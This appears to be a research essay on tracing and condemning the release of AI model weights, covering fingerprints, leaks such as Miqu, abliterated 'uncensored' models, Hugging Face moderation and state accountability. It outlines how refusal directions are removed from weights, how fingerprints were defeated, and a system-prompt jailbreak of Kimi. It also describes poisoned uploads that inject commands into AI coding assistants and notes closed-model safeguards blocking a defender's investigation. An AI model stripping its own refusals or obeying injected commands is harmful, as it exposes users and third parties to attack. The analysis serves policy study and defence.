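That is weak evidence compared with a match across millions of weights. The spread tends to change gradually from layer to layer, and any two gradual curves can be highly correlated. Huawei's defenders replied that the same method gave scores of around 0.85 for pairs of models nobody had accused. If so, 0.927 is a little high but doesn't prove copying. HonestAGI needed to show how often unrelated models score that high, as Zhu and colleagues do with their shuffles.

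Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the claim. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Then a second anonymous author, who claimed to work on the Pangu team, posted an account accusing colleagues of passing off Alibaba's models as their own. Reuters reported that it could not find out who was behind HonestAGI. Alibaba does not seem to have made any public accusation, and no independent body has ruled on the matter.

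Readers could judge HonestAGI's statistical claim without knowing who made it, because anyone could download both models and repeat the calculation. The second author's story, however, depends on whether he really worked there, and he could not prove that without risking his job.

Alibaba had published Qwen 2.5-14B under a licence that lets others build on it, so if the accusers were right, Huawei's offence was to lie about where its model came from. Huawei denied the copying and did not argue that copying was acceptable, much as both sides in Syria denied using gas without defending its use.

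### Planted marks

A custodian can also plant a mark in a model before anyone else gets it. Xu, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained 11 models to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt. A suspect model that gives the same odd reply is almost certainly a copy. The mark doesn't noticeably affect ordinary use, and it survives some kinds of further training.

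A custodian needs more than one secret prompt, because using a prompt in public reveals it. Nasery, Hayase, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 prompt-and-reply pairs into a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters without making it less useful. The pairs persisted after the ordinary training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

A deliberate attack is more likely to defeat a mark than further training alone. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente, Kaz and colleagues got past all ten recent schemes they tested while keeping the models useful. Planted marks therefore work best against people who don't know about them or don't bother to look for them.

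A mark that is the same in every copy shows only that the model came from the custodian. To find out which recipient leaked it, the custodian has to give each recipient a copy with a different mark. Cryptographers call this traitor tracing, a term from a 1994 paper by Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor about identifying pay-television subscribers who supplied pirate decoders.

A mark of this kind can be a string of ones and zeros hidden in the weights. With 64 bits, an innocent recipient's string has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of matching exactly. But later training can change some of the bits, so the custodian has to accept imperfect matches. If it accepts any string with up to 16 of the 64 bits wrong, the chance of an accidental match rises to about 1 in 26,000, though longer strings lower it again.

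Recipients might also pool their copies and publish a blend. In 2003 the computer scientist Gábor Tardos designed a code that still points to at least one of the people involved. Against a group of five, the code needs about 25,000 bits to keep the chance of accusing any particular innocent recipient below 1 in 10,000. That is very little in a file with billions of weights, but the code works only if enough of the bits survive.

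### What a match is worth

Suppose a custodian has given marked copies to 1,000 recipients, and one of them has leaked the model. Each is equally likely to be the source. The real source's mark always matches the leaked file, and an innocent recipient's matches 1 time in 10,000. The custodian checks one recipient and finds a match. The probability that this recipient is the source is

(1/1,000) ÷ (1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.91

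The result is lower than the 99.99% one might expect from the error rate, because any of the 999 innocent recipients could match by accident. It changes a lot with the number of recipients and the quality of the mark.

| Recipients | Chance that an innocent one matches | Probability that a matching recipient is the source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.91 |
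| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 |

The custodian can do better by checking all 1,000 recipients. If only one matches, and the source is certainly on the list with its mark intact, that recipient must be the source. But a hacker may have taken the custodian's own unmarked copy, or later training may have erased the mark. If there is a 20% chance that the leak came from outside the list, and a 10% chance that a recipient's mark did not survive, the probability that a single matching recipient is the source is still about 0.96.

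Access logs, which record which account downloaded which file and when, also improve the odds. If only 50 of the 1,000 recipients had downloaded the leaked version before it appeared online, a match with one of those 50 has a probability of about 0.995 of being correct. In the case of numbat, burner22 gave details that would help Anthropic if true, including the exact training step and the claim that this was a compressed copy for the team that evaluates models. Few people could have had access to that copy. A real leaker would have been rash to publish such details, although a clever one might have invented them to send investigators after the wrong team.

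All these figures concern an account, which someone other than its owner may have used. If investigators think that one matching account in five has been hacked or shared, the 0.91 probability for the account becomes 0.73 for its owner. That is below the 75% certainty that condemners need in the earlier example from Baliga and colleagues, so by that standard the custodian could trace the release to the account but not blame its owner.

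The problem is worse when the recipient is an organisation. If 50 employees of a matching company could read the file, and nothing else distinguishes them, the average employee has a probability of less than 2% of having released it. The company can search its own logs, but those also record only accounts. The Discord group that got into Claude Mythos Preview used a contractor's credentials. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access when the story broke, so Anthropic's logs had not yet led it to shut the group out.

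### Miqu

The January 2024 leak of a Mistral model is the best-known case in which a planted mark may have led to the source. An account called Miqu Dev put a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, and someone posted a link to it on 4chan. Users noticed that it expected prompts in Mistral's format and answered much like Mistral Medium, which the company did not offer for download. They guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized" (compressed).

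A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that the model was his company's. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the original model by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

Mensch did not explain how Mistral had found the culprit. The most obvious explanation is that each customer's copy had its own watermark, so the company could look up whose copy had leaked. Or the watermark may have been the same in every copy, and the customer may have admitted the leak. Either way, the watermark alone is unlikely to have identified one employee, so Mistral probably also had the customer's help.

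A descent test on Miqu would have pointed to Llama 2, so someone who knew only that result might have blamed Meta, which had nothing to do with the leak. Users came closer to the truth with a much cruder method, comparing Miqu's answers with Mistral Medium's.

Mistral never publicly named the employee or the customer, so the public had nobody to condemn, though the employee may have faced consequences at work. Mensch responded almost affectionately, suggesting on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. Like Meta, Mistral had no obvious interest in embarrassing people it had chosen to trust.

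### The impurities and the aircraft

After the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017, laboratories found impurities in the poison that matched the Syrian government's stock. Rebels might have captured or stolen some of that stock, but this was much harder to argue because an aircraft dropped the sarin and the rebels had no aircraft.

Most methods for tracing weights provide the same kind of evidence as the impurities in a chemical weapon. A descent test or a planted fingerprint shows whose model it was, but someone else may have stolen and released it. A separate watermark for each recipient, like a serial number on a shell, shows which recipient's copy was released but not who released it.

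The aircraft was good evidence because few people could have flown one. A helicopter needs a crew and a base, and people on the ground can see and hear it. Anyone with an internet connection can upload model weights, so the upload alone hardly narrows the list of suspects. Hugging Face can see an account's email address and IP address, but a careful uploader can open a throwaway account and hide their IP address.

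If the weights are difficult to copy, that might still help identify who released them, as the aircraft did in Syria. Several terabytes leaving a company's network should be noticeable, and only a few people may be able to send them. Smaller models are easier to take, and Miqu, in its compressed form, would have fitted on a memory stick. Villagers near Kafr Zita could see the helicopters for themselves, but outsiders can see a custodian's network records only if the custodian publishes them or a court demands them.

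## Does condemnation reach pseudonymous uploaders and the sites that host them?

Condemnation sometimes does little even when everybody knows who released a model. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning expert with a YouTube channel, published the model GPT-4chan under his own name, and 360 people signed a statement against him within weeks. If the statement failed to shame him, a similar one is unlikely to shame someone who uploads under an invented name. The condemnation had more effect on the site that hosted his model.

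### A releaser with a name

Kilcher started from GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI (AI Business, *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*). He trained it further on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a 4chan board known for racism and conspiracy theories, then ran ten bots on the board without telling its users. Mellor (2022), in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'*, reports that the bots made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, a tenth of everything posted there. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download, and titled his video about it "This is the worst A.I. ever".

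Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused Kilcher on 6 June of experimenting on people without their consent. The next day Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, announced that his staff had hurriedly added a gate to control who could download the model. People had downloaded it more than 1,000 times by the time the company cut off access altogether. Delangue called the bots "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have discouraged Kilcher if he had asked. But he also credited the model, which had beaten GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, with exposing the test's limits.

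The statement came later that month from Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University. The signatories, who included staff of DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote that Kilcher's "actions deserve censure". They objected mainly to the bots, which had posted hateful comments while passing as people. They accepted that someone might have good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as to detect it, and they did not propose a rule against publishing such models. They also admitted that their field lacked norms for responsibly developing and deploying language models. Christopher Manning, who signed, said much the same a year later when reporters asked him about LLaMA.

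Kilcher called the episode a prank and said he had twice asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete instance of harm without getting an answer. Within a year he was among the leaders of OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, so other developers of open models evidently hadn't shunned him. In the earlier inequality, the chance of blame p was 1, but the loss S was small because his collaborators and audience did not think much worse of him.

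The condemnation made the model harder to get, because Hugging Face stopped offering it. But people could still find it elsewhere. The instructions for text-generation-webui, a popular program for running models at home, later directed users to a torrent.

### Models that no longer refuse

Most people who publish altered models attract far less attention than Kilcher, and many use pseudonyms. A common kind of upload is the abliterated model, an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

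In 2024 a team led by Andy Arditi showed why it is easy to remove a model's refusals. In the models they studied, refusal depended largely on one direction in the model's internal activity, a pattern that is strong when the model is about to refuse and weak when it is about to comply. Researchers find the pattern by averaging the model's internal activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracting one average from the other. They can then adjust the weights so that the model can no longer produce the pattern. This costs very little compared with training a model, and it leaves most of the model's other abilities intact.

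*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, relays a November investigation by the AI publication Transformer, which reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" returned more than 8,000 results. Either figure is a tiny share of the site's roughly three million models, and many entries are probably repackaged copies of others. But they include versions of most of the models that matter. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

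Hugging Face's content policy forbids models meant for damaging or breaking into computer systems or for writing malicious code. In early October 2026 the site removed a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that an account called Audnai had uploaded and advertised for offensive cyber operations. Audnai's other models stayed up, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account was offering a version that it said had produced ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes.

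Hugging Face seems to have acted on how Audnai described the model rather than on what it could do. A model that no longer refuses requests can help with a break-in even if its page doesn't mention one. Anthropic had found in testing that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, with its safeguards removed, complied with every harmful request in the test. An uploader can apparently keep such a model on the site by calling it a research tool.

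In fairness to Hugging Face, the same file can help a security team test its own network or a criminal attack someone else's. A file's description is weak evidence of purpose, but a host that doesn't know the uploader has little else to go on.

### A reputation among admirers

Whoever runs the Audnai account lost one file in October. Unless someone connects the account to a person with an employer, critical articles about it do that person very little harm. An account can also gather downloads, likes, followers and a place on the site's trending list. Uploaders can therefore gain prestige under a pseudonym among people who regard removing refusals as a service.

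4chan users cheered the LLaMA leaker, but that leaker never built up a body of work. Accounts that specialise in abliteration publish month after month under one name and get credit for it. One of the most prolific is called Huihui, and users who repackage its models often keep that name in the title, which suggests that downloaders treat it as a mark of quality. Criticism sometimes adds to such a reputation, because someone looking for a model that will answer anything may take an article about an upload's dangers as a recommendation.

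The labels make a virtue of what critics condemn. Calling a model "uncensored" implies that refusals are censorship, and calling it "heretic" turns the stigma into a boast, just as Cuba, in Adler-Nissen's account, treated its stigma as a source of pride.

Hosts can also deter uploaders by threatening their prestige. Suppose a new upload brings an uploader 5 units of esteem. If the host only ever removes the offending file, the uploader loses at most those 5 units and ends up no worse off than if they had not uploaded it. If the host instead closes the account, the uploader also loses the following gained from earlier uploads. If that following is worth 50 units, a 10% chance of closure is enough to cancel the gain from the new upload. Removing one file and leaving the rest, as Hugging Face did with Audnai, gives up most of this leverage.

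A host could restrain its best-known uploaders by closing accounts, without learning who they are. This would not restrain someone with a new account and no following, and a popular uploader could tell followers elsewhere where to find a new account.

### Heretic and its author

The "heretic" tag comes from Heretic, a program that automates the removal of refusals. Its author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, publishes and defends it under his own name. According to 何, he describes an abliterated model as essentially a machine that answers whatever people ask, and says most of the demand comes from legitimate research.

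Better attribution would change nothing here, because Weidmann isn't hiding. Iraq in the 1980s was a known violator that other governments had reasons not to condemn, whereas many people don't see Heretic as a violation at all. The critics also disagree with each other. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, thinks free distribution carries obvious risks but accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate security flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Arditi wants a middle course in which researchers study how to customise models without removing all the safeguards.

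Nobody has measured how much of the demand comes from security researchers, so Weidmann's claim is hard to check. Even if he is right, the few people who want a model for attacks could do disproportionate damage. But withdrawing Heretic would achieve little, because the method is public. Attackers also don't always need an abliterated copy. Researchers at Mindgard spent a week on Kimi 2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and got it to abandon its restrictions by tampering with its standing instructions.

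The company Abliteration.ai sells access to open models with their safeguards removed, including a version of GLM-5.3, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by SC Media. It openly offers them for offensive cyber operations. Its co-founder, whom the report calls only Devon, says the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by modelling what attackers do. The company advertises the feature its critics object to, so it presumably expects this to attract more customers than it drives away.

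### The open-weights letter

Publishing weights in general has far more respectable defenders than abliteration does. On 24 July 2026, a group of 25 companies and other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, published a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. By 27 July it had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land. The Trump administration was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models at the time, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

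In the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), the signatories argue that open models increase competition and give customers control over their own data. They concede that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models are not safe by default, since they too can fail or be breached.

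The letter's signatories were defending developers who publish their own models, not leaks or abliterated copies. One signatory was CrowdStrike, a security company whose chief executive, George Kurtz, has warned that open models come without guardrails and naturally attract malicious users. His warning is consistent with the letter, because the signatories accept the danger and dispute only the remedy. But it would be hard to make publishing weights shameful while most of the industry publicly supports it.

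Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and its critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its sales of closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not hinder attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

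Amodei thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones, since developers can hardly monitor their use and can't withdraw them. He proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to get, whereas producing and distributing a defence takes years.

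The disagreement is largely about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model, and the answer may differ between fields. The signatories have a good example from computer security. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open models to investigate, because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models mistook its work for an attack and blocked it. That example is not evidence about biology, where defenders cannot repair people as quickly as software. Amodei's worry about biology is a forecast, and he says testing should settle the matter.

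The developer Iaso (2026) argues in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that mandatory testing would amount to a ban, because officials would decide which models people may release and only big companies would benefit. The exemption for less capable models answers part of this objection. But a fair test of an open model has to assume that someone will strip out its refusals within days, while a closed model can pass with its safeguards in place. The same test would therefore block the open release of some models that would be acceptable as closed ones. Amodei mentions research on new training methods that might make open models safer, which would narrow the gap between open and closed models if it succeeded.

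Price took Assad's denials as a sign of what governments considered disgraceful. By the same reasoning, the stigma in July 2026 seems to have fallen on the company that had declined to defend open weights, since it was the one under pressure to explain itself. Amodei's denial seems consistent with his earlier writing, but he evidently thought it would be damaging to let people believe the claim he was denying.

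### The party with an address

Hugging Face has a chief executive, an office in Brooklyn and a published content policy, so critics know whom to blame for what it hosts. Journalists, researchers and politicians have criticized it most persistently over sexual images of real people, which almost everyone condemns. The policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" or involving minors.

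In July 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*, from the European non-profit AI Forensics, tested how well Hugging Face enforced this. The researchers took the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces, which are small applications that run on Hugging Face's own servers, and asked each model, in one short prompt, to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the top nine did so. In a wider audit of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking the images they produced, and none checked users' requests.

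AI Forensics also set up its own image-editing Space, which recorded requests but produced no pictures. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the Space received 1,081 submissions within a week, although nothing on its page suggested sexual content. About 73% (roughly 790) were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or sexualise someone, and 95% of the people targeted were women. About 6.7% of the sexual requests (some 50) concerned a minor.

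These are percentages of requests, so a few persistent users could account for many of them, and one test Space may not be typical. The audit of safeguards doesn't have that weakness, and it is more damaging to Hugging Face.

Two days after AI Forensics published the study, US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Delangue to ask how Hugging Face reviewed Spaces, how many it had removed and how victims could report them (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Like the senators who wrote to Meta about LLaMA, she questioned the company and did not ask it to identify individual uploaders. Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers used, but said that it could not filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform.

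On 5 August AI Forensics answered that objection with a prototype that tests whether a Space can produce such images. Hugging Face could run a test like this on each Space without reading every user's requests. AI Forensics says its prototype automatically found Spaces that could, but this doesn't prove that the method would be cheap or accurate at full scale. Hugging Face also has less excuse with Spaces than with downloads, because a Space runs on its machines and the company can switch it off.

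Earlier criticism had brought partial results. Civitai, another site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The Oxford Internet Institute expected the change to remove all 35,000 deepfake models it had studied. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The payment companies didn't need to know who the uploaders were, but their pressure worked only on the site that depended on them.

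Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when reporters contacted Hugging Face that July, a spokesperson invited them to flag offending models. The company removed some of the models they sent. Nearly a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the company still hosted many others. Neither the United States nor Britain had an explicit ban in force on distributing such tools at that point, so Hugging Face mostly risked embarrassment.

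Hosts may also give more weight to whoever can hurt them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face removed several models that imitated the Chinese president's voice but kept similar ones of President Biden. China had blocked the site, a move the company called "regrettable". The inconsistency may have been an oversight, but a host that hopes to regain access to China has a reason to avoid offending its president.

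### Nvidia as the next owner

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The purchase has not closed, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027.

A larger owner has more to lose from disgrace. Nvidia depends on governments for export licences, and many of its customers would not want their supplier in the news for hosting tools that digitally undress children, so its S in the earlier inequality is far larger than Hugging Face's was in 2022. Politicians can also pressure it in more ways, and it can afford staff to check uploads.

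Nvidia's other interests favour leaving models up. It sells the chips that people use to run open models, and it led the open-weights letter. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) reports that its founder Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, promised among other things that anyone could keep uploading and downloading the models they choose. The US Justice Department is reportedly asking whether the purchase would harm Nvidia's competitors (Tom's Hardware, *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*), so Nvidia has reason to avoid any removal that could look like favouring its own products.

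These promises need not protect tools that break the site's rules. If Nvidia enforced those rules more strictly after the sale, that would be evidence that condemnation works better on hosts with more to lose. Abliterated models are a harder case because many of Nvidia's own customers consider them useful.

### Torrents have no front desk

Hugging Face can delete a model from its servers, but not the copies people share by torrent, as they did with LLaMA and GPT-4chan. If 50 people each share a complete copy and legal threats stop 49 of them, the last one can still supply everybody else.

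Hosts that refuse a model still make it somewhat harder to get. Torrents are slow when few people are sharing, and the model disappears when the last of them stops. Users also have to find the torrent, usually through a website whose operator can be asked to remove the link. A determined attacker will put up with all this, but a teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may not. A torrent is an even poorer substitute for Spaces, because the user also needs a computer powerful enough to run the model.

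### Malware in "uncensored" uploads

Anonymity also puts the people who download these models at risk. In November 2026 the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model collections on Hugging Face and found five, all posing as "uncensored" models, that could infect users' computers. People had downloaded them 2,428 times, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

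Two came from an account called Mir2k, which had attached a remote access trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of a computer) to the end of the model file. Software that runs models never reads that far, so the trojan did nothing at first. On 26 November the uploader changed the small script that prepares each prompt, and the model began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan. The other three came from a different account and targeted AI coding assistants. When a user typed "What is", these models sent the assistant an instruction to download and run a script.

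Five collections out of 3.27 million is very few, though a scan can find only the tricks it was designed to detect. People who want a model without restrictions may also be more willing than most to trust a stranger's file, and less willing to complain afterwards.

Even people who admire abliterated models would condemn an uploader who infects other users. The obstacle here is anonymity, because condemnation cannot reach an uploader who abandons the account, even if the whole community is angry. All five uploads were still online on 27 November.

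Users can protect themselves by downloading only from accounts with a long record, which makes an established pseudonym both more valuable and worth imitating. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in May a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, many of them probably faked. Mir2k seems to have borrowed another uploader's pseudonym, as the most popular of the five infected models, with 1,488 downloads, had "Huihui" in its title.

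## Could states hold each other to restraint if a release can pass as a leak?

A government can publish model weights through a throwaway Hugging Face account as easily as anyone else can. The United States and China have no agreement to withhold the weights of models above a certain capability, and disagreement over whether open release is wrong at all would make one hard to negotiate. Suppose they sign one anyway. A year later, an account with no history uploads the weights of a model above the limit, and within days outside researchers show that they came from a Chinese company. China says that thieves took them, and the United States has to decide whether China broke the agreement.

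### Four explanations

| Explanation | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The state ordered the release | Intercepted orders; officials who prepared for the upload before it happened | Prompt arrests, open logs, heavy losses for the state's own industry |
| An insider acted alone | A copy that only one small team could reach; a large download from one employee's account | The same files on a foreign server weeks earlier |
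| An outsider stole the weights | Malware and odd traffic in the company's network; other files from the same break-in on sale | Complete logs with no trace of an intrusion |
| The company was careless | An unprotected storage folder, or a link sent to the wrong people | Files in the upload that were never in that folder |

The explanations can overlap. Carelessness lets thieves in, and a state can order an insider to post the files, or learn of his plan and do nothing. Nearly all the evidence in the table is inside the company's network, and the company has to obey the government suspected of the release.

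Motive helps a little in identifying who released a model. A state whose companies lead the field gives away its advantage by publishing their best model. A state whose companies are behind might gain, because a free model takes customers from rival companies. But an intelligence service might also steal a foreign company's weights and publish them to embarrass the owner, so Washington would be a suspect too.

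The accused government's behaviour after the upload is also evidence, but a refusal to cooperate is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks. Suppose American officials begin with a 10% probability that China ordered the release, 25% that an insider leaked the weights, 40% that someone stole them and 25% that carelessness exposed them. China then refuses to let anyone examine the company's logs. Suppose a government that ordered the release would refuse 90% of the time. An innocent one might also refuse, since the logs would show foreigners how the company works, perhaps 40% of the time after a theft or an insider's leak and 50% after carelessness. The refusal then raises the probability of an order only from 10% to about 19%, far below the 75% that condemners needed in the example from Baliga and colleagues. If China had opened the logs, the probability would have dropped to about 2%.

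### The Shadow Brokers

Something similar has already happened to the United States. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools and offered to auction more for bitcoin. The security company Kaspersky matched unusual encryption code in the files to the Equation Group, its name for a hacking team that researchers widely believe is part of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Intercept, a news site, found a string of characters in the files that also appeared in an NSA manual that Edward Snowden had leaked. It took less than a week to identify where the tools came from, but ten years later no government has publicly said who the Shadow Brokers were.

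Investigators considered three of the four explanations. That same month the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who kept a huge hoard of secret files at home. He got nine years in prison for keeping them, but prosecutors never charged him with passing them on, and the Shadow Brokers kept posting while he was in jail. Reuters reported that investigators were also looking at an operative who had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers may have found them. Snowden and others suspected a direct Russian operation. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of some of the tools since March 2016, five months before the first post. Hardly anyone suggested that Washington had ordered the release, because it so obviously harmed the United States.

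In April 2017 the group scolded President Trump in a post for, among other things, the missile strike on the Syrian airbase a day earlier. Within a week it published EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had fixed the flaw a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed the update. In May the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June the NotPetya malware, which also used EternalBlue, spread from Ukraine and paralysed companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. A White House assessment put its damage at more than $10 billion, though EternalBlue doesn't account for all of it, because NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords.

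The NSA drew criticism before the users of its tools did. Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of the tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. Vladimir Putin also blamed American intelligence. In December 2017 the United States and Britain accused North Korea of WannaCry, and in February 2018 they accused the Russian military of NotPetya, which it had launched six weeks after Putin's remark. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer and six Russian officers. North Korea and Russia deny involvement.

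The publishers received almost none of the condemnation because critics could not identify them. Criticism of the NSA was loud, but no state imposed sanctions on the United States or made it pay for the damage. In November 2017, the White House did publish its rules for deciding when agencies should report software flaws instead of keeping them secret. This was a modest result, and it concerned the hoarding of flaws more than the NSA's failure to guard its tools.

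### Answerable for the file, whoever uploaded it

If nobody can find the publisher, other states could agree in advance to hold the custodian's state responsible. Applied to weights, the argument has five premises:

1. A file of weights shows whose model it is, even when nobody can show who uploaded it.
2. Only the state where a company operates can force it to guard its weights properly.
3. Proper guarding would prevent most releases, whether by insiders, thieves or careless staff.
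4. Threats against uploaders deter little, because uploaders expect to stay hidden.
5. A state that pays for every release will make its companies guard their weights, and it gains nothing by disguising an order as a leak.

The idea comes from the debate about nuclear terrorism. "Terrorists have no return address. But states do," the political scientist Graham Allison writes in his foreword to Decker's *Before the First Bomb Goes Off* (2011). He wants states that knowingly let terrorists obtain nuclear material to face anything from reparations to military retaliation. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposes a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate even against a state that had merely failed to secure the material. The official US threat to hold states "fully accountable", by contrast, is deliberately ambiguous and does not commit Washington to retaliate,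 according to the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*.

International law has a milder precedent. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. Albania did not pay the compensation until the 1990s.

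The first premise is sound for most files, though a descent test on Miqu would have pointed to Meta. The second is mostly right. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of security for weights. They thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level, which should withstand the most capable state hackers. Nobody knows whether the third premise holds. David Lindner, the security chief who called the Mythos breach inevitable, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had. He offered no evidence, but many people would believe a story of theft just as readily.

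Some arithmetic tests the fifth premise. Suppose the penalty for a release is 100, and there is a 60% chance that somebody will leak the weights during the agreement whether or not the state orders a release. Under the custodian rule, which punishes every release, ordering one raises the state's expected penalty from 60 to 100, an increase of 40. Under a rule that punishes only orders, the increase is 15 if an order has a 20% chance of exposure and an innocent state has a 5% chance of false blame. The custodian rule also gives states more reason to improve security, since halving the chance of a leak cuts the expected penalty by 30, compared with almost nothing under the other rule.

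Above an 85% chance of a leak, the custodian rule deters orders less than the other rule does, because the state expects to be penalized anyway. Even at 60%, a state that never meant to cheat would expect to lose 60 by signing, which is a strong reason not to sign.

### Would a state risk it?

A custodian rule would be unnecessary if states could not hide behind leakers. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that states could not hide behind terrorists. They reason that a leader who doesn't fear retaliation could simply attack, so giving a bomb to terrorists makes sense only if the sponsor is likely to remain anonymous. They used a large database of conventional attacks to see how often that happens.

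The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff"* (2013) reports that investigators identified the group responsible for about 40% of attacks that killed at most four people, 73% of those that killed more than 100, and 97% (36 of 37) of those that killed ten or more on the soil of the United States or a major ally. Lieber and Press argue that the group's sponsor is then easy to identify because few countries sponsor terrorists, most groups have one sponsor, and Pakistan was the only sponsor with a bomb or the material for one. They credit phone intercepts, informers and tips from allies far more than laboratory work, according to the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*.

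A reader of *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), their blog post summarising the article, raised the possibility that a state with semi-independent security forces might sponsor an attack and then blame an expendable part of its own apparatus. This possibility matters most for weights. Press replied that if an adviser proposed to Iran's supreme leader that they give Hezbollah two nuclear bombs and tell the world that a rogue commander stole them, the adviser would be hanged.

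Press's argument is persuasive for bombs, because no ruler would rely on the mercy of a state that had just lost a city, but it is weaker for weights. Investigators try hardest when many people have died, and an upload kills nobody on the day. It resembles the small attacks, with their 40% attribution rate, until somebody uses the model to do great harm, and by then the source may be hard to trace. A state that hands over a bomb also needs a group it trusts, which narrows the search, whereas one officer with a laptop can upload a file. Terrorists also often claim their attacks, while a state posing as a thief would keep quiet.

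A state that deliberately hands over nuclear material may also be the wrong culprit to focus on. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts the findings but considers a deliberate handoff far-fetched, and worries more about terrorists stealing the material. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, similarly points out that Lieber and Press assume the material comes from a state, not from an individual such as A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. Theft and insiders are also the likelier explanations when model weights get out, so a state could blame them for a deliberate release if it expected others to believe it.

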